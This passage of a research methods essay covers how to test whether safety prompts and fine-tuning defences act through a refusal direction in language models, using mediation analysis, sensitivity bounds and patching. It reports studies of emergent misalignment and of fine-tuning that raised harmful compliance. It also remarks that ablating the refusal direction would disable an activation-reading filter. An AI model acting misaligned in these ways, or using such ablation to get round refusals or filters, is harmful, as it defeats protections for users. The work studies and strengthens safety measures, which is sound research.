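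Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, provide both kinds of evidence. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. For each request, the team measured how far training had moved the activation away from refusal and how much more harmful the answer had become. The rank correlations between these two measures were 0.475 and 0.277. They could arise without a causal link if training changes everything more on some requests than on others.

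The team then repeated the training with a penalty on the shift. If $d_\ell$ is the shift along the direction at layer $\ell$ and $S$ is a set of layers, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \gamma \, \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\ell \in S} d_\ell^2.$$

In the 7B model, penalising five layers lowered the rate of harmful answers to 11.3%. In the 3B model, penalising seven layers nearly eliminated the shift in those layers but did not restore safety, because the shift persisted in later layers. Extending the penalty to 14 layers lowered the rate to 10.0%.

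So the shift in the first seven layers was not necessary for the harm in the 3B model, despite the correlation. In the 7B model, the safety gain may have come partly from a change in style. After ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful answers were concentrated in responses with long written reasoning, and the penalty made the 7B model write such reasoning less often.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) address the same problem for emergent misalignment in *BLOCK-EM*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow data, such as bad financial advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They call activation shifts alone "only correlational". They kept 20 shifted features that could both cause misalignment when steered in the original model and reduce it when steered in the misaligned one. They then penalised any movement of those features in the harmful direction during training.

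Misalignment fell from 40% to 21% with a moderate penalty and to 2.8% with a very strong one, but 12% of answers were incoherent under the very strong penalty. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because they had shifted most, reduced misalignment partially or not at all. That comparison makes this one of the better examples of causal evidence, and it suggests that we can learn little about a feature's importance from how much it shifted.

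With longer training, however, misalignment returned despite the penalty. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's at every answer token removed it again. The effect therefore still passed through that layer, apparently along directions the penalty didn't cover. The 20 features carried much of the effect in a short training run, but training could also produce misalignment without them.

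Persona vectors offer another way to block a shift. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced these directions in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can flag risky training examples by how far they move the model's activations along such a vector. Developers can also add the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the shift, training no longer pushes the model to learn it. If the trait then fails to appear, that suggests training would otherwise have produced it through the vector.

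Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied this method to three models while training them on data that promotes hallucination. Even at the highest strength, the models still hallucinated at rates of 70.0% to 94.6%, so training could produce most of the trait by other routes. The "hallucination" vector had a much larger effect on compliance with harmful requests. On one benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, while general knowledge scores hardly changed. Each result comes from a single training run, but the drops are large and appear in all three models. A developer who saw only the safety scores might have credited the improvement to less hallucination.

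### Filters and retrieved text

Some safety measures leave the model unchanged. An output filter, for example, checks a finished answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. The model has already computed every activation by then, so $M(0) = M(1)$, both indirect effects are zero, and the filter's whole effect is direct. This holds even for a filter that reads the model's activations and blocks an answer when the projection is high. Ablating the direction would disable such a filter, even though the filter doesn't change the projection. The exception is a system that returns the blocked answer or a warning to the model and asks it to try again, because that text becomes part of the next input.

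A filter can also hide the effect of other measures. If it catches every harmful answer, adding a safety prompt will make no difference to what users see, and there will be no total effect to divide into direct and mediated parts. A researcher studying the prompt should therefore score the answers before they reach the filter.

Retrieved text, such as a passage from a safety policy that the system looks up for each query, acts like a safety prompt, so the same four runs apply. Because the passage depends on the query, the researcher should save it and reuse it in every run. Otherwise, a change in the retrieved text could be mistaken for an effect of the patch.

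## How sensitive the answer is, and what to report

A researcher who only observes the projection can't rule out that another factor drives both the projection and the refusals. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong that factor would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser call this step crucial.

### Correlated errors

Of the two regressions fitted to recorded runs, one predicts the projection and the other predicts refusal. Each regression's errors are the differences between its predictions and what happened. If sequential ignorability holds, the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. They are positively correlated if some queries have unusually high projections and the model also refuses those queries unusually often for reasons other than the projection.

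Imai and colleagues use this correlation, $\rho$, as their sensitivity parameter. In a linear model without interaction, the mediated effect is

$$\frac{a\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\left(\tilde\rho - \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

where $a$ is the prompt's average effect on the projection and $\sigma_2$ is the standard deviation of the projection's errors. A third regression, predicting refusal from the prompt alone, has errors with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and $\tilde\rho$ is their correlation with the projection's errors. The data supply everything except $\rho$, so the researcher tries a range of values. At $\rho = 0$ the formula gives the usual product $a \times b$, and at $\rho = \tilde\rho$ the effect vanishes.

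In the earlier example of this product, $a$ is 2, $b$ is 10 percentage points and the estimate is 20 points. If $\sigma_1$ is 40 points and $\sigma_2$ is 2, then $\tilde\rho$ is 0.5. A correlation of 0.3 would cut the effect to about 9 points, and a correlation of 0.5 would eliminate it.

Imai and colleagues applied the method to the experiment on news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. They estimated that the public-order report lowered tolerance of the Klan by 0.510 points through students' concern for public order, with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.969. The estimate reaches zero only at $\rho = -0.68$, and its interval includes zero only for $\rho$ between −0.79 and −0.49. They consider the finding fairly robust.

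A correlation of −0.68 is easier to judge in terms of a confounder. $\rho^2$ equals the share of the mediator's unexplained variance that the confounder accounts for, multiplied by the same share for the outcome. Here the product must reach 0.46, for example 68% of each. Even a confounder that explained everything left over in one variable would need to explain 46% in the other. (Imai and colleagues put this minimum at 27.7%, which doesn't seem to follow from their formula.)

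The sign of $\rho$ matters as well. Conservatism, the confounder they worried about, would probably make $\rho$ positive and the true effect larger than the estimate. With a safety prompt, $\rho$ is again likely to be positive, because harmful queries have higher projections and more refusals, but here accounting for a positive $\rho$ shrinks the estimate.

Some published estimates are much more fragile. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire-Related Changes* examines whether migration explains how bushfires affect the distribution of Australian doctors. Its estimates cross zero at a $\rho$ of about 0.10, so a confounder that explained 10% of the leftover variance in both the mediator and the outcome could reduce them to zero. Their intervals include zero even at $\rho = 0$.

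This analysis covers only confounders that precede the treatment. Even a reassuring $\rho$ therefore doesn't rule out bias from recanting witnesses, which are probably the more serious problem in a transformer.

### E-values and bounds

Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, avoid the linear model and describe the confounder with two ratios. The first, $R_1$, is how many times more likely the outcome can be at one level of the confounder than at another, for treated subjects with the same mediator value. The second, $R_2$, is how many times more common any level of the confounder can be among treated subjects than among untreated subjects with that mediator value. Together they can distort the direct effect, measured as a ratio of risks, by at most

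$$\frac{R_1 R_2}{R_1 + R_2 - 1}.$$

If the two ratios are equal, each must be at least $R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$ to explain away an observed ratio $R$. This threshold is called the E-value. In their example, a gene variant multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 1.72 through routes other than smoking, so the E-value is 2.83.

Many E-values are smaller. *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours* reports values from 1.29 to 1.57 for most of its significant effects and warns that a fairly weak confounder could explain those effects.

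In the earlier example where harmfulness confounded the projection, the researcher who ignored harmfulness estimated the crossed cell at 40% and the refusal rate with the prompt at 50%. The ratio of the second to the first is 1.25, which has an E-value of 1.81. With the prompt, the model refuses harmful queries nine times as often as harmless ones. Among runs with low projections, harmful queries are 1.6 times as common without the prompt as with it. This second ratio compares untreated with treated subjects when the concern is that the estimated indirect effect is too high. Confounding with ratios of 9 and 1.6 can distort the estimate by a factor of up to 1.5, which is more than enough to explain away the 1.25.

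Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, derive a comparable limit for differences in percentage points:

$$|\Delta| \le \sqrt{v\,\chi}.$$

$\Delta$ is the error from treating runs that happened to have a given projection as typical of all runs in that condition. The variance $v$ measures how much the outcome depends on the confounder, and $\chi$ measures how unusual the mix of queries is at that projection. In the harmfulness example, refusal rates of 90% and 10% give $v = 0.16$. Harmful queries make up 75% of prompted runs with high projections but 50% of prompted runs overall, so $\chi = 0.25$. The limit on $\Delta$ is 20 points, which equals the error in that example (70% instead of 50%). In practice, it is hard to choose $v$ and $\chi$ for a confounder that nobody has measured.

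### A slightly wrong direction

Patching makes $\rho$ irrelevant, because the researcher sets the projection. But it depends on other choices, above all the direction.

Let $r$ be the unit direction that really controls refusal, $\hat r$ the researcher's estimate and $c$ their cosine similarity. The safety prompt moves an activation by $a$ along $r$. Suppose that the rest of the shift, $e$, has no component along $\hat r$. The researcher then measures a shift of

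$$\hat r \cdot (a\,r + e) = ac.$$

Patching adds $ac$ along $\hat r$, and this moves the activation along the true direction by

$$r \cdot (ac\,\hat r) = ac^2.$$

Error in the estimated direction reduces the patch's effect twice, once in measuring the shift and once in applying it. If the estimated and true directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the patch recovers only 64% of the shift the prompt causes. It recovers 81% at 0.9 and 25% at 0.5.

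This is why patching the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example moved the refusal entry by 1.8 instead of 5. The cosine similarity there was 0.6, and 0.6² × 5 = 1.8.

A patch that recovers 64% of the movement may recover none of the effect or all of it, depending on how much movement refusal requires. Suppose the prompt moves the activation by 5 and the patch moves it by 3.2. The patch has no effect if refusal requires a movement of at least 4, but it reproduces the whole effect if refusal requires only 3.

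The supposition about the rest of the shift will often fail, because a safety prompt changes many things besides refusal. Let $b$ be the prompt's shift along the part of $\hat r$ that is perpendicular to $r$. The patch then moves the true projection by

$$ac^2 + bc\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

With $a = 5$ and $c = 0.8$, this is $3.2 + 0.48b$. If $b$ is 3.75, the patch moves the true projection by exactly 5, the same as the prompt does, so the wrong direction looks perfect. If $b$ is 10, the patch moves it by 8, or 160% of the prompt's effect. If $b$ is −10, the movement is −1.6, and the patch pushes the model away from refusal. An imperfect direction can therefore do something other than underestimate the effect, and dividing a measured effect by $c^2$ is not a safe correction.

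The true direction is unknown, so $c$ is too. The researcher can estimate the part of the error due to the limited number of prompts by computing the direction separately on each half of them. If the two estimates have independent errors, their cosine similarity is about $c^2$, the fraction that a patch with either one would recover under the first supposition.

Braun measured how many examples such directions need to become stable, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each set, he compared directions from small random subsets with the direction from all 500 examples. For most sets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 examples and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the subsets were drawn from the same 500 examples. Braun and colleagues found that directions from 5 to 30 examples varied too widely to compare.

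However, more data won't fix a poorly chosen contrast. Braun and colleagues derived directions from the same examples using different types of prompt, and the cosine similarities between those directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If one of them were the true direction and the first supposition held, patching another would recover between 0.5% and 74% of the movement. A researcher testing a refusal direction should build it in more than one way, for example by contrasting refused with answered harmful requests as well as harmful with harmless requests.

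### Other choices that can change the result

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists the source and destination prompts, the size of the patched unit and the behavioural measure among the choices that affect patching results. For a safety prompt, each choice suggests a rerun:

| Choice | Rerun with | What a large change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Neighbouring layers, then all layers together | The result is specific to one layer, or later layers rebuild the projection. |
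| Token positions | The last input token, then every shared token | Part of the effect travels through other tokens. |
| Size of the edit | 50%, 100% and 150% of the swap | The full swap lies near a threshold, or larger edits disrupt the model. |
| Comparison prompt | No text, then several neutral texts of equal length | Length or position contributes to the effect. |
| Judge | A second judge, plus human labels for a sample | The result depends on how the judge defines refusal. |

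Some errors by the judge shrink the measured effects without changing the indirect effect's share of the total. Suppose the judge catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 10% of other answers. Every difference between two runs then shrinks by a factor of 0.8. In the first constructed example, the total effect would fall from 70 to 56 points and the total indirect effect from 50 to 40, but the share would still be 71%.

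Judging errors that differ between runs are worse. Suppose the patched run with the prompt produces some garbled answers, and the judge counts them as refusals, raising the measured refusal rate from 40% to 50%. The total indirect effect falls from 50 to 40 points while the total effect stays at 70, so the share drops from 71% to 57%. Human raters should therefore label a sample from each of the four runs without knowing which run each answer came from.

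### Averages that hide reversals

An average effect of 20 percentage points could mean that the patch turned answers into refusals on 20% of queries, or that it did so on 50% and turned refusals into answers on another 30%.

This is a realistic concern. In the study by Braun and colleagues, steering moved a third of answers the wrong way overall, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual question sets. Agreement between the individual shifts predicted more reliable steering, and so did clear separation of the two kinds of answer along the steering vector.

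Those results come from one model and from average shifts. Patching avoids part of the problem, but it still assumes that one direction suits every query. Researchers can check this before patching by computing the safety prompt's shift for each query and measuring how closely the shifts agree. Afterward, they should report how many queries moved each way, using repeated samples so that ordinary variation between replies isn't mistaken for a reversal.

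### Intervals

The queries are a sample, so each effect needs a confidence interval. The simplest method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly draws queries from the test set at random with replacement and recalculates the effects each time. Whenever a query is drawn, all four of its outcomes should be included.

Pairing the runs by query can make the standard error much smaller. Suppose a patch lowers refusals from 60% to 50% on 200 queries by turning 20 refusals into answers and changing nothing else. The paired standard error is about 2 points, so the fall is clear. Treating the runs as two separate groups of queries gives a standard error of about 5 points, and the same fall could be due to chance.

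Resampling only the test queries treats the direction as exact. To account for error in the direction, the researcher also resamples the instructions used to find it, recomputes it and repeats the patched runs. This takes a lot of compute, but a few dozen directions would show whether the result depends heavily on which instructions were in the set. If the researcher used data to choose the layer, they should also repeat that choice for each resample.

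Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for methods that search a model for circuits, resampling the data 100 times and rerunning the entire search each time. Small changes in the data or settings often produced very different circuits. Even the indirect effect of a single connection, computed exactly, varied greatly from one input to another.

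A test of one direction chosen in advance should be more stable than these searches, which select a subset of many connections. But choosing the direction in advance doesn't reduce variation between inputs, and an average over 50 similar queries may generalize poorly to other queries.

When the interval for the total effect includes zero or comes close to it, researchers should report only the effects in points, not the mediated effect's share of the total. In the Klan experiment, the mediated effect of −0.510 is 94% of the total effect of −0.540, but the interval for the total runs from −1.206 to 0.126. With the mediated effect held fixed, a total of −1.206 would make the share 42%, and a total of 0.126 would make it −405%. These aren't proper limits for the share, because the two effects vary together, but they show that the 94% is very imprecise.

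### Random directions as a null

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people expressing emotions, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. The standard analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, because many methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends comparing each finding with what the same method produces when the supposed mechanism is absent.

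A language model with random weights doesn't write refusals, so it has no effect to split into direct and mediated parts. Random directions in the trained model are a more useful comparison, but the edits have to match in size. Swapping the projection onto a random direction changes very little, because such a direction barely overlaps with the shift the prompt causes in the activations. To match the edits, the researcher can move each activation along the random direction by the same amount as in the refusal patch.

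One random direction isn't enough, because with $K$ of them the smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, reached when the refusal direction has a larger effect than every random one. A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 random directions, and 0.01 requires at least 99. The result also depends on which outcome is measured. In Goel and colleagues' test on Llama, a random shift produced most of the fall in explicit refusals but little of the fall in refusals overall.

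The null must also go through the same selection. With 32 layers and a threshold of 0.05 for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 81% if the tests are independent. A researcher who reports the best of 32 layers should compare it with the best of 32 layers for each random direction. A stricter null comes from shuffling the "harmful" and "harmless" labels before computing the difference in means, which removes the contrast between harmful and harmless examples but leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged.

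Even when a result is strong against these nulls, several explanations may fit it equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this problem from sampling error. Redundant mechanisms can cause it, and different interventions might help resolve it, but more queries won't.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) say in *Position* that papers making causal claims about language models rarely state the assumptions behind those claims. They first examined ten well-known papers, including *Interpretability in the Wild* and the paper by Makelov and colleagues. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five supported a causal claim with a measure such as the size of an ablation's effect without explaining why the measure justified the claim, and three more did so in part.

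They then had two people code 30 papers, and again report no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used such a measure in place of an argument, depending on how they settled the coders' disagreements. Papers on activation patching did best, with two of seven doing this under the stricter rule.

The audit is weaker than those counts suggest. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is, and only one person coded the first ten. For the 30 papers, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether the full paper had a section on assumptions. They also agreed only modestly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full-text reading of ten papers is better evidence, but the sample is small.

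The proposal doesn't depend on the counts. Lin and Liu ask each paper to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to justify the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show what happens if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

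For patching, they name three assumptions: the patched components account for every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the outcome measures what the researcher cares about. A mediation claim doesn't need the first assumption unless the researcher claims that the direction carries the whole effect. A patch can measure the effect through one projection even if many other routes exist, because their contribution counts as direct.

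Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for specific assumptions and possible refutations. This seems right, because readers learn very little from "we assume consistency" but can check "we assume that a projection lowered by hand acts like one lowered by rewording the prompt, and we tested this on eight rewordings."

### A test in order

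For a claim that a safety prompt works through a refusal direction, a full test could run as follows.

1. **Write down the claim.** Name the safety prompt, comparison prompt, model, queries, outcome, direction, layers and token positions. Say which indirect effect the claim concerns. An example is "Most of this prompt's effect on refusals of harmful requests, compared with neutral text, depends on its raising the projection at every layer."
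2. **Fix the result that would refute it.** If "most" means more than half of the total effect, write that down before running the test.
3. **List the assumptions.** Pair each one with a check, and say what failure would mean.
4. **Separate the data.** Use one set of prompts to find the direction, a second to choose layers and positions, and a third, with different topics and wording, for the test.
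5. **Measure the total effect.** If its interval includes zero, stop or collect more data, because there may be nothing to divide.
6. **Make the four runs for every query.** Sample several replies per run. Confirm that patching a run with its own projections changes nothing.
7. **Run the nulls and rival directions.** Use random directions with edits of equal size, shuffled labels, and related directions such as harmfulness.
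8. **Look for damage.** Compare the patched activations with natural ones, count garbled answers, and read a sample from each run.
9. **Vary the choices.** Repeat the test with other layers, positions, edit sizes, comparison prompts and judges. Report every result, not just the best.
10. **Report all four cells.** Give both indirect effects, the direct effect and the interaction in percentage points, with paired intervals that include the error in the direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat a large interaction as a warning that the conclusion may depend on the choice of prompts. Add a share only if the total effect is clearly different from zero.
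11. **Predict something new.** Use the patching results to forecast refusal rates for rewordings that move the projection by different amounts, then run them.
12. **Compare the result with the refutation fixed in step 2.** Suppose the total effect is 70 points, so that "most" requires a total indirect effect above 35. For simplicity, treat the 70 as exact. An interval from 42 to 58 supports the claim, one from 28 to 44 leaves it undecided, and one from 10 to 25 refutes it.

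The verdict in step 12 is valid only if the earlier checks pass. If random directions have the same effect, or the patched model writes nonsense, the experiment hasn't tested the claim. Even then, a low result refutes the claim only for the direction the researcher used. If directions from two halves of the data have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the patch may have moved the true projection only about half as far as the prompt does. The researcher should then find a better direction before concluding that the prompt works by another route.
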